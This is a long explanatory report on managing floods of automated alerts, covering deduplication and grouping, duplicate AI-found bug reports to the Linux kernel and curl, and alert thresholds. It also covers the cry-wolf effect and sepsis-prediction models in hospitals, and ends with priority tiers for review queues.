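Different kinds of alerts can also belong together because they concern the same person or machine. Ndichu and colleagues describe attacks that unfold over hours, days or weeks. An attacker might send a deceptive email, steal a password, move to another machine, gather files and send them out of the network. Each step can trigger an alert in a different tool, and each alert may look minor on its own.

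Software that links alerts by shared accounts, machines and times can combine hundreds of them into one incident. It also helps the reviewer see the sequence of events, which a list of separate alerts would hide. But the links are uncertain, since two alerts on the same machine on the same day may be unrelated.

Much recent research on removing duplicates and grouping alerts uses graph neural networks, which learn from networks of linked alerts, users and machines. Ndichu and colleagues found that most evaluations used a small family of public benchmarks, and only a minority measured computing costs or the time analysts saved at realistic alert volumes. The methods may work well in practice, but there is little evidence yet of how much reviewing they save.

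### Grouping by similarity

Some alerts share no reliable fields, especially when they consist mostly of text. Software can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then merges alerts whose similarity exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off removes more duplicates but also merges more alerts about different events. If alerts A and C both resemble B, a simple method groups all three even when A and C have little in common.

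DeepCASE, a system that Ndichu and colleagues review, clusters alerts that follow similar sequences of events, so analysts can label a whole cluster at once. In an evaluation that included real company data, this cut analysts' workload by about 90%. The system needs a history of events, and an attacker could in theory insert events to change which cluster an alert falls into.

Language models can compare two descriptions of a fault even when the wording differs completely, but they are slow and costly to run on every alert. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a small model on all of the company's raw alerts and used a language model only on the alerts that remained.

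### Duplicate AI-generated bug reports in 2026

Nobody can remove duplicate reports before they reach reviewers on the private security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. By March 2026 the list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Most of the reports were sound, but many researchers were finding the same bugs because they were running the same AI tools on the same code.

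Greg Kroah-Hartman, a kernel maintainer, writing as greg k-h (2026) on a security mailing list, said that different groups were reporting the same bug within the few days it took to merge a fix. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) reprinted a May message in which Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, called the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed "enormous duplication". Maintainers were spending their time telling people about fixes merged weeks earlier. The list was private, so reporters couldn't see what others had sent.

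The kernel developers responded by asking people to treat bugs found with AI as public and to send them straight to the maintainers of the affected code. According to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page, reporters should not publish a way to reproduce such a bug, because that could cause harm. They should only mention that they have one, so that maintainers can ask for it privately.

Duplicates are especially burdensome when each report takes a long time to judge. Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that he also sees duplicates because several people run the same tools. He estimates that each issue takes hours to days to assess. A reviewer may have to do much of that work before recognising that a report is a duplicate.

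Some companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws, now use software to catch duplicate reports. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) describes two approaches. HackerOne uses AI agents to close clear-cut duplicates and spam. Immunefi, where submissions rose 136% year on year in the first nine months of 2026, introduced a tool that can flag a duplicate before the researcher submits it. A duplicate caught at that point takes up no reviewer time, and the researcher can still object if the two bugs are different.

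Grouping would have done much less for Google, which paused part of its open-source bug bounty in October 2026. Google said the vast majority of the automated submissions were invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). Grouping does not reduce the number of cases when the false reports are all different. Before building a grouping system, a designer should sample the queue and count how many alerts are repeats.

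### How clinicians respond to repeated alerts

Repeated alerts may also change how people respond to other alerts. Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

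The researchers counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient in the same year. For the median clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats. (The paper's abstract has these two figures the wrong way round.)

Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Each estimate holds the other factor constant. These are relative changes, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would be expected to accept about 14% with one more per visit.

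Neither the number of patients a clinician saw nor the number of visits made a difference. The researchers also followed six newly introduced reminders to test for desensitisation. Response to only one, a flu vaccination reminder, started high and then fell, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, but the result does not support it.

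The study also shows what happened after a clinician's first decision about a patient:

| | Later repeats dismissed, if the clinician dismissed the first alert | Later repeats dismissed, if the clinician accepted the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 88% | 52% |
| Drug alerts | 99.9% | 58% |

Clinicians accepted only about one in a thousand repeats of a drug alert they had already dismissed, so a system could stop repeating these alerts and lose almost no accepted ones. By contrast, they accepted about one in eight repeats of a reminder they had first dismissed, perhaps because they had been short of time at the first visit. For reminders, a longer gap between repeats seems more sensible than never repeating them.

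The study was observational, so it didn't test whether removing repeats would raise acceptance, and clinicians who received more repeats may have differed in other ways. Oddly, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which suggests that such differences existed. The researchers think this result might reflect something they didn't measure, such as patients taking many medicines. The pattern for repeated drug alerts was similar in size to that for reminders, but it was not statistically significant after adjustment, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

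The researchers also measured whether clinicians accepted an alert, but not whether they were right to accept it. Many dismissals are correct because the clinician has information about the patient that the system lacks. A higher acceptance rate after grouping would therefore be encouraging, but would not prove that patients were safer.

### A cloud system that removed 95% of its alerts

Yu and colleagues report a much larger reduction at the internet company. On one of its gaming platforms, which serves tens of millions of users, more than 10,000 rules raised about 300,000 alerts a day. Many of these alerts had nothing to do with failures. Some stayed active all the time because their thresholds were too low, and others appeared on a schedule, such as when machines restarted every night.

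AlertGuardian works in three stages:

- A small model looks for alerts that fire regardless of what is happening. The developers add an artificial alert that fires every minute, and the model scores each real alert by how closely it resembles the artificial one. The system discards alerts that score 0.7 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.
- A language model reads the remaining alerts for each minute, along with company documents and records of past incidents. It decides whether an engineer needs to act. If so, it writes one summary with up to five alerts, the probable cause and a suggested fix.
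- Separately, a group of language-model agents proposes changes to the rules that produce the most noise, and engineers approve or reject them.

The small model cut the platform's alerts by 95%, to about 15,000 a day, or ten a minute. That is still far more than people could review, so the language model's decision about whether to notify anyone matters just as much. Yu and colleagues report that this decision was right 98% of the time. The average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21, but this is a before-and-after comparison on one platform, so other changes may have contributed. The summaries, which save engineers from looking up the cause, may account for more of the improvement than the drop in alerts.

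The system sometimes discards important alerts. Its F1 score for keeping critical alerts was 0.92. This score combines the share of kept alerts that are critical with the share of critical alerts that are kept. If the two shares were equal, the system would have lost 8% of the critical alerts. If every kept alert were critical, it would have lost about 15%. The researchers identified critical alerts from engineers' incident reports, so an alert about a problem that nobody reported would count as noise.

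The first stage mostly filters alerts, discarding them instead of attaching them to a case. Two methods closer to grouping did worse in the same tests. One suppressed any alert that resembled another from the previous minute and removed 87% to 88% of alerts. The other kept one alert from each cluster and removed 89% to 91%. Both also lost more critical alerts than AlertGuardian did, apparently because an important alert could resemble an unimportant one.

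The engineers accepted 80% to 83% of the proposals to remove a duplicate rule, but only 28% to 29% of the proposals to combine similar rules. Combining similar rules risks missing something that one of them used to catch.

### What people lose when alerts disappear

Fewer alerts don't always help people solve the underlying problem. Stanton and colleagues describe a 1989 control-room study in which Sanquist and Fujita compared a conventional alarm display with an advanced one that used logic to cut the number of alarms by 80%. Operators using the advanced display took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control.

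Sanquist and Fujita suggested that the extra actions might reflect better diagnosis. The advanced display also colour-coded its alarms, unlike the conventional one, so the study can't show that the missing alarms caused the slower recovery. But a 1985 study by Baker and colleagues also failed to show that a logical alarm-reduction system improved performance.

Stanton and colleagues' explanation is that alarms that look redundant can keep operators informed about how a fault is developing, and without them operators have to search for that information themselves. This fits the ethylene-plant test, in which filtering made operators feel less busy but didn't reduce the gas the plant had to burn. Losing this information probably matters less for a reviewer judging separate accounts than for an operator steering a plant through an upset. It still matters for a nurse following one patient for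 hours, because a run of repeated alerts may show that the patient is not recovering.

Repetition can itself be evidence. One failed login means little, but 500 in a minute probably mean an attack, so some security tools add up repeats when they rank a user or machine by risk. The duplicate Linux reports were informative too. According to the Linux kernel project's reporting rules, bugs found with AI often surface with several researchers on the same day. The kernel developers therefore treat such bugs as public, since an attacker with the same tools could presumably find them as well.

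The most serious risk is that a group hides a second event. If a reviewer closes a case as a false alarm and the software adds every later alert from that account to the closed case, nobody will see a real attack that starts an hour later. An attacker could exploit this by triggering a harmless alert first. The risk grows as alerts are compressed further. Ndichu and colleagues cite a method that shrinks the record of an attack by 97.5% and warn that such summaries can obscure rare attack paths.

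### Safeguards

Designers can keep most of the benefit of grouping if they follow a few rules.

The software should keep every alert and show the reviewer how many there were, when the first and last arrived, and how they differ. Alertmanager's single message about a network fault works this way, because it lists each affected copy of the service. Alertmanager also has a much cruder option, which limits the number of active alerts with the same name. Above the limit, it drops new alerts and records only how many, so an engineer can see that alerts are missing but not which ones.

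A case should reopen when something important changes, even if a reviewer has already dismissed it. Important changes include a rise in severity, a new type of harm, a new victim or a sudden jump in the number of repeats. The reopened case should show what changed so that the reviewer doesn't dismiss it again from memory.

Every de-duplication window and mute should also expire. Alertmanager lets engineers silence matching alerts, but only for a set time, and by default it repeats an unresolved notification after four hours. Without an end date, a mute set up for a weekend of maintenance could still hide alerts a year later.

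Finally, a reviewer should check a random sample of grouped cases to see whether all the alerts in each one concern the same event. If reviewers often have to split cases, the key is too broad or the similarity cut-off too low. If they keep finding the same event in separate cases, the key is too narrow.

### Effect on the invented example

Suppose the designer in the invented example groups flagged sessions by account and type of harm within a one-day window, and this removes 30% of the alerts, about the share of repeats that Ancker and colleagues found. That leaves 728 cases.

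Some people try more than once, so the 50 harmful sessions come from 35 distinct incidents. The 40 flagged sessions belong to 28 of those incidents. Grouping therefore reduces the number of real items in the queue from 40 to 28, but the team loses no incidents and still catches 80% of them (28 of 35). A designer who compares the number of real alerts before and after grouping would wrongly conclude that grouping had discarded 12.

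These figures assume that the detector flags either all the sessions in an incident or none. If it missed sessions at random, repeat offenders would be easier to catch. With 15 incidents of two sessions each and 20 of one session, it would find about 30 of the 35 incidents.

Grouping removes the same proportion of real and false alerts, so the predictive value stays at 3.8%, but it saves reviewers time. At ten minutes a case, 728 cases take 7,280 minutes, so reviewer utilisation falls from about 480% to about 340%.

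The actual saving will probably be smaller, because a case with four sessions takes longer to read than a case with one. If the average review time rose to 12 minutes, utilisation would be about 400%. At a little over 14 minutes, grouping would save no time, because the 728 cases would take as long to review as the original 1,040 alerts. The designer should therefore measure review time again after grouping.

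Even at ten minutes a case, the team can review only 172 of the 728 cases it now receives each day. If the grouping is right, each case concerns a different event, so any further cut means that reviewers will not see some events.

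## Setting the alert threshold

After grouping, the team in the invented example still has 728 cases a day and time to review about 172. Most detectors give each case a score, and the *threshold* is the score at which a case becomes an alert. Raising the threshold is the simplest way to close the gap. It removes false alerts but also misses more real cases, so the designer needs to know how many of each to expect.

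### How misses trade against false alarms

Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* traces the theory to radar and communications work in the first half of the twentieth century. Psychologists adopted it in the 1950s and 1960s to explain how people detect very faint stimuli. The theory has separate measures for how well a detector tells harmful cases from harmless ones and how readily it raises an alert. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the same measures work for a person, a machine or the two together.

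If the scores of harmless sessions form one bell curve and the scores of harmful sessions form another further to the right, *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate instead.) The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means that the detector is biased against raising alerts.

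d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the invented detector, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(1%) is −2.33, so d′ is 3.17 and c is 0.74. If the designer raises the threshold until the hit rate falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.2%, d′ becomes 3.13 and c becomes 1.31. The detector distinguishes the sessions about as well as before, but it needs more evidence to raise an alert.

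Each threshold gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve, so getting onto a higher curve takes a better model or better data.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented detector's AUROC is about 0.99, yet 96% of its alerts are false. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* found AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.99 for machine-learning models. Several of the studies it covered reported a high AUROC without analysing threshold choice or alert burden, so readers cannot work out a nurse's workload from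 them.

### Choosing a threshold for six reviewers

At the stricter threshold, the hypothetical detector flags 30 harmful sessions and about 200 harmless ones. If grouping again removes 30% of the alerts, 161 cases remain, 21 of them harmful. The predictive value rises from 3.8% to 13%, and the cases take up 75% of the reviewers' time.

If the team kept the old threshold and reviewed 172 of the 728 cases at random, it would see only about 7 of the 28 real ones. With the stricter threshold it sees three times as many, even though the detector misses 14 of the 35 incidents instead of 7.

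The table adds two more thresholds on roughly the same curve:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cases a day | Real cases among them | Real cases seen in 172 random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1% | about 2,200 | about 32 | 2 or 3 |
| 80% | 1% | 728 | 28 | about 7 |
| 60% | 0.2% | 161 | 21 | 21 |
| 40% | 0.03% | about 37 | 14 | 14 |

If the team could review every case, a lower threshold would always find more real ones, and the 60% setting would miss 7 that the 80% setting catches. The stricter threshold is better only because the team can't read 728 cases. A threshold can also be too strict. At a 40% hit rate, the reviewers would have nothing to do for most of the day. The best threshold for this team produces about as many cases as the team can review.

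Random selection represents a team that reviews alerts in the order they arrive. A team that instead sorted the 728 cases by score and read the top 172 would do about as well as one with the stricter threshold, because stopping at the 172nd case has the same effect as raising the threshold.

Before hiring more reviewers, the designer should look at the cases that a lower threshold would add. Going from the 60% setting to the 80% setting adds 567 cases, of which 7 are real. That is 81 reviews, or 13.5 hours of work, for each extra incident found. The added cases have a predictive value of only 1.2%, which the average of 3.8% obscures. A hospital might pay for 13 hours of a nurse's time to find a patient in danger, but a company would not pay for that much work to find a spam account.

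### Tuning the detector and the reviewers together

Designers often tune the detector for the best detection and false-alarm rates, then hand the result to the reviewers. In a mathematical analysis, *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) found that this setting was not the best one for the machine and the person together. It modelled them as two noisy, partly overlapping sources of evidence about the same process, and the combined result depended heavily on how the person monitored. Sorkin and Woods concluded that adjusting the machine to suit the operator's workload could bring large gains.

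A common way to tune the detector alone is to maximise the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, known as Youden's index. For the invented detector, this gives a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of about 6%, or roughly 5,800 alerts a day (4,100 cases after grouping). The index is misleading because it gives a percentage point of either rate equal weight, even though one point of the hit rate is half a harmful session a day and one point of the false-alarm rate is 1,000 harmless sessions.

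Hospital researchers still use this index as a reference point. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied it to a sepsis model in 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. The best-balanced threshold caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all patients. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold flagged 36%.

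### The cry-wolf effect

The calculations so far assume that reviewers treat every alert the same way, however many are false. If people respond less to a system that often raises false alarms, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*, a low threshold takes up reading time and also makes reviewers less responsive to correct alerts.

The most thorough laboratory test is by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. They ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers of product while the participants also ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic. The system had a fixed hit rate of 80% and a fixed false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied only the base rate of faulty containers, which gave predictive values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Participants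 practised with feedback and then saw the true figures.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was right. By the second half, they responded to about 16% of alarms when the predictive value was 10%, and to nearly all of them when it was 70% or 90%. The average response rates look like the probability matching that Ancker and colleagues describe, but the individual data look different. Of the 35 students who faced a predictive value of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all of them.

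Manzey and colleagues review earlier experiments whose results differ in the details. Getty and colleagues found in 1995 that people responded quickly when at least 39% of alerts were correct, and slowly when 25% were. Also in 1995, Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alerts about as often as the alerts were correct, and only about 10% responded to all of them or none.

Ignoring an alarm that is usually false is a reasonable choice for someone who can't check it, and students who did so in the experiment ordered more chemicals. But the experiment penalised misses and false alarms equally, and their consequences are not equal in a refinery or a cockpit. For such places, Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding rule to respond to every alarm, like the one airline pilots have for collision warnings.

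### What changes when people can check

The second experiment gave 80 new participants a "check" button that showed the true state of the container. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false (a predictive value of 10%), participants checked most of them, and no one ignored as many as nine in ten. They decided correctly on 98% of these alarms, compared with 82% at a predictive value of 70%, where many participants trusted the alarm without checking.

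Checking reduced the number of orders participants completed. Where half or more of the alarms were false, they completed about 60 orders, compared with about 75 for people in the first experiment who could not check.

A third experiment made each check take about 14 seconds, and people checked only slightly less. The fourth experiment kept the shorter check but added another task. Participants ignored most alarms when the predictive value was 10%, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90% of them. At 30%, checking was still the most common response.

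A dedicated reviewer of AI alerts is like the participants who had the check button, because opening the case is a way to check the alert. For these reviewers, a low predictive value is probably tolerable while the workload is moderate, but it becomes dangerous when they have a lot of other work. A threshold that fits the team's capacity therefore also helps prevent the cry-wolf effect. A ward nurse who gets the same alert in the middle of other duties is closer to the situation in the fourth experiment. The participants were students in sessions of under an hour, and the lowest predictive value they faced was 10%, well above the 3.8% in the invented example, so real reviewers could behave worse.

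*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* starts from the finding that users tend to disregard the advice of imperfect automated aids even when that advice could help them.

### Trusting the silence

Raising the threshold is also risky, because people come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that all is well. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished *compliance* (acting when the system raises an alert) from *reliance* (doing nothing when it is silent). He argued that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance.

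Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in 2007 with 32 students who tracked a target while an imperfect aid monitored a set of gauges. As Meyer predicted, misses affected only reliance, the students' trust in the aid's silence. False alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, the students' readiness to act on an alarm, and hurt overall performance more than misses did. However, Manzey and colleagues found that participants kept trusting silence when most alarms were false, as long as silence was usually right. It is still unclear whether false alarms reduce reliance.

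When harm is rare, nearly all unflagged sessions are harmless, so reviewers' experience gives them little reason to doubt that a session without an alert is safe. In the invented example, 10 of about 98,960 unflagged sessions are harmful at the lower threshold, so 99.99% are harmless. The stricter threshold misses twice as many harmful sessions, but 99.98% of unflagged sessions are still harmless. Reviewers could not notice that difference in their daily work. They would see it only by deliberately sampling sessions below the threshold.

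### Cry-wolf evidence from real workplaces

Results from field studies are more mixed than those from the laboratory. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 warnings from American air-traffic-control centres that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% of the warnings were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came.

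This fits the experiments with a check button. A controller watches the aircraft continuously and can judge a warning at a glance. The predictive value of about 55% is also far higher than that of most AI alerts. The study is good evidence that false alarms need not cause a cry-wolf effect, but we can learn little from it about reviewers who have no other information about the case.

Hospital monitors have a much lower predictive value. Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and timed their responses to bedside monitor alarms. In their first study, published in 2015, 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when the patient had set off more of these needless alarms in the previous two hours, as the cry-wolf effect predicts.

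The team's larger study, in 2017, covered 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which about 0.5% needed action. Nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond. This time the number of recent needless alarms did not affect response time. Nurses responded faster when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm (about one minute), when they had only one patient, and when the patient had earlier had an alarm that needed action. They responded more slowly with each hour of the shift.

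Neither study could assign alarms at random, so a busy or complicated patient might explain part of any pattern. The second study suggests that nurses decide which alarms to hurry for based on the type of alarm and what they know about the patient. That is sensible, but it requires alarms with different meanings to look different.

### Missing rare targets

A reviewer who opens every case can still miss some of the real ones. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

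Later experiments traced most of the effect to what signal detection theory calls the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they say yes. People who rarely find anything need more evidence, and they also stop searching sooner. Their ability to tell a target from clutter changes much less.

The effect also appears in trained professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped known cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases were positive.

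A higher threshold therefore also helps by making real cases less rare in the queue. As a rough illustration, suppose reviewers in the invented example missed targets at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found. They would miss about 22% of the real cases at a predictive value of 3.8%, and about 15% at 13%. Unlimited review of the 728 cases would then find about 22 real ones instead of 28, and review of the 161 would find about 18 instead of 21. The advantage of unlimited review would shrink from about 7 real cases to about 4. The true loss could be quite different, because reading an account history for ten minutes is a different task from searching a picture for a knife.

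### Sepsis alerts from 2021 to 2026

Sepsis models provide the best public record of how alert thresholds perform in practice, because outsiders have tested one model at many hospitals. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays. At the threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, or about one in eight.

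Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported a far higher figure from the same study, 109 patients evaluated for each case found. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Staff evaluate eight patients per case if they look once at each flagged patient and count sepsis at any later point in the stay. The figure rises to 109 if they respond every time the score is high and count only sepsis that begins within four hours.

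The study's AUROC of 0.63 also confused people. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* wrongly says it means the model was right 63% of the time. The model's hit rate was 33%.

Epic's second version came out in 2022, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. At each one they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and then counted how many alerts staff would evaluate for each true one:

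| Health system | Threshold score | Alerts per case, whole stay | Alerts per case, sepsis within 12 hours | Alerts per case, sepsis within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 8 | 35 | 69 |
| Oregon | 29 | 4 | 26 | 60 |
| Emory (Georgia) | 37 | 7 | 22 | 24 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 35 | 4 | 21 | 43 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and threshold. At the same 60% hit rate, predictive value per patient was 7% to 14% for the old version and 13% to 26% for the new one. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

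The results slightly overstate the new model's performance. The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The model was also already in use, so its alerts may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis.

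The threshold column matters most to a hospital choosing a setting. To catch the same share of cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. Epic's recommended starting point of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. A hospital therefore has to run the model silently on its own patients first, as Mass General Brigham did, rather than copy another hospital's threshold.

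At Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold flagged 8.7 patients per true case, or 5.1 among patients admitted through the emergency department. These figures used the definition of sepsis the model was trained on. Under two other standard definitions, the positive predictive value fell from 11.4% to 6.8% and 5.9%, or roughly 15 and 17 flagged patients per true case. Dutta and colleagues also found that no threshold raised the positive predictive value above 50%.

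Silencing repeat alerts doesn't fix a threshold that is too low. Tuttle and colleagues tested the same version near Boston and silenced each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one. The hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance. They think early false alerts silenced later ones in patients who were about to develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour rule and found that it produced many fewer alerts, but the predictive value stayed low.

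### Rival sepsis models

COMPOSER-LLM, which ran in two emergency departments in San Diego, has the most impressive predictive value (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). It raises an alert at once if a patient's score is above 0.75. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model checks the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that mimic it. The system then raises an alert only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

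In live use this raised the predictive value from 25% to 58%, with the hit rate unchanged at 71%. That is fewer than two alerts per true case, far better than any figure for Epic's model, but 18% of the patients in this test had sepsis, against about 3% in most of the Epic studies. Based on the published figures, the system flagged about 11% of the patients without sepsis. With the same rates and a base rate of 3.3%, its predictive value would be about 17%, or six alerts per case, similar to Epic's second version. That may slightly underestimate the system, since sepsis was probably harder to distinguish in the San Diego patients than in a general hospital population.

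Adding the language model still cut the false-alarm rate from about 48% to 11% without reducing hits, which no change of threshold could have done. The extra information from the notes improved the trade-off between hits and false alarms. Two of the researchers read the records of 50 patients with false alerts and agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection, so many of the false alerts were worth reviewing.

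Another rival won FDA clearance in April (FDA, 2026). Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* reports that, across 7,732 hospital encounters, the device flagged 79.4% of those with sepsis and 10.5% of those without. At a base rate of 3.3%, that is about five alerts for each case correctly flagged.

Children are the hardest group because sepsis is so rare among them. TechTarget reports a test of Epic's children's model on 166,943 emergency visits in New York, 189 of which involved sepsis. The model caught 36% of the cases with a predictive value of 3%, or about 33 alerts for each case caught. Its false-alarm rate was only a little over 1%, similar to the invented detector's.

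For adults with a base rate near 3%, the current models flag roughly four to nine patients per true case, and staff who respond to every high score handle several times as many alerts. It is harder to establish whether the alerts save lives. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a system whose patients had an 18.7% lower relative risk of dying in hospital when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. But staff may have responded faster when patients were more obviously ill or shifts were better staffed, and the review rates the study at serious risk of bias.

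### One threshold for different groups

A single threshold can work very differently for different groups of patients. At a threshold of 25, the model that Tuttle and colleagues tested caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. In patients over 69, it caught 67% of cases and flagged 32% of those without sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 23% of the younger group and 14% of the older group had sepsis, so a hospital could probably find more cases without adding to reviewers' work if it lowered the threshold for younger patients and raised it for older ones.

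To check this, the hospital would compare the cases just above and just below the threshold in each group. If the extra alerts turn out to be real more often in one group than in the other, reviewing time should move to that group until the two rates are about equal. Small groups may have too few true cases for a reliable comparison. In the Boston study, 54 young patients had sepsis in two and a half months, and a hospital with similar numbers would need to collect data for much longer.

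## Sorting alerts into priority tiers

At the stricter threshold, the team in the invented example gets 161 cases a day and has time for about 172. It can read them all, but a violent threat shouldn't wait behind 40 suspected spam accounts. A *priority tier* is a class of alerts with its own response time and its own way of reaching the reviewer. Sorting alerts into tiers changes the order in which the team reviews them without changing their number.

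### What a tier promises

Calling an alert "high priority" achieves nothing unless somebody then treats it differently. For every tier, the designer has to decide how soon a reviewer will look, whether the alert interrupts people or sits silently in a list, and who must answer. The invented team might settle on this:

| Tier | Cases a day | Real cases among them | First look within | How it arrives | Who answers |
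|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 5 | 15 minutes | A page that interrupts | A named reviewer, then a backup |
| Medium | 24 | 8 | 4 hours | Top of the queue, no interruption | The next free reviewer |
| Low | 129 | 8 | 2 working days | Silent list | Whoever has finished the rest |

A high-tier case is much more likely to be real than a low-tier one, but the low tier still contains more real cases. "Low" should mean that a case can wait. A team that took it to mean "probably nothing" and stopped opening low-tier cases would miss more than a third of the real cases it receives.

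Eight pages a day is little more than one interruption per reviewer. The 15-minute promise is harder to keep, because the detector runs overnight, when the six reviewers are off duty. The company needs either an on-call rota or an automatic holding action, such as freezing the account until morning.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi that sorts its alerts into three colours. A language model checks the patient's record whenever the clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. An earlier version ran only when someone clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Green is a tick that needs no action. Yellow is a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician has to read and acknowledge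 before going on, though the clinician still makes the decision.

### Combining severity, urgency and confidence

*Severity* is how much harm follows if the alert is real and nobody acts. *Urgency* is how quickly the chance to prevent that harm runs out. *Confidence* is the probability that the alert is real. Process plants usually set an alarm's priority from severity and urgency. The priority of a model's alert needs to reflect confidence as well, because so many of these alerts are false.

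Reviewers should open alerts in order of urgency, which is how much harm an hour's delay adds. Urgency is easy to confuse with severity. A credible threat to attack a school next month is more severe than a fraudulent transfer that will clear in an hour, but the reviewer should probably open the transfer first.

Reviewers can generally keep the total cost of waiting lowest by dividing the average cost of an hour's wait for each alert by the length of its review, then taking the alert with the highest result first. Queueing theorists call this the *cμ rule*. Suppose one suspected fraud is 60% likely to be real and would cost the victim $500 an hour, so waiting costs $300 an hour on average. Its review takes ten minutes. Another is 90% likely to be real and would cost $200 an hour, so waiting costs $180 an hour on average, and its review takes five minutes. If the reviewer starts with the larger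 fraud, the smaller one waits ten minutes, at an average cost of $30. If the reviewer starts with the smaller one, the larger waits five minutes, at an average cost of $25, so the smaller one should go first.

The rule assumes that harm builds up steadily, which is wrong for a patient who will be beyond help after two hours. Few teams can price an hour's delay anyway. Most use a lookup table instead, along these lines:

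| Harm if the alert is real | Less than an hour to act | Less than a day | More than a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | High | Medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Medium | Low | Low |
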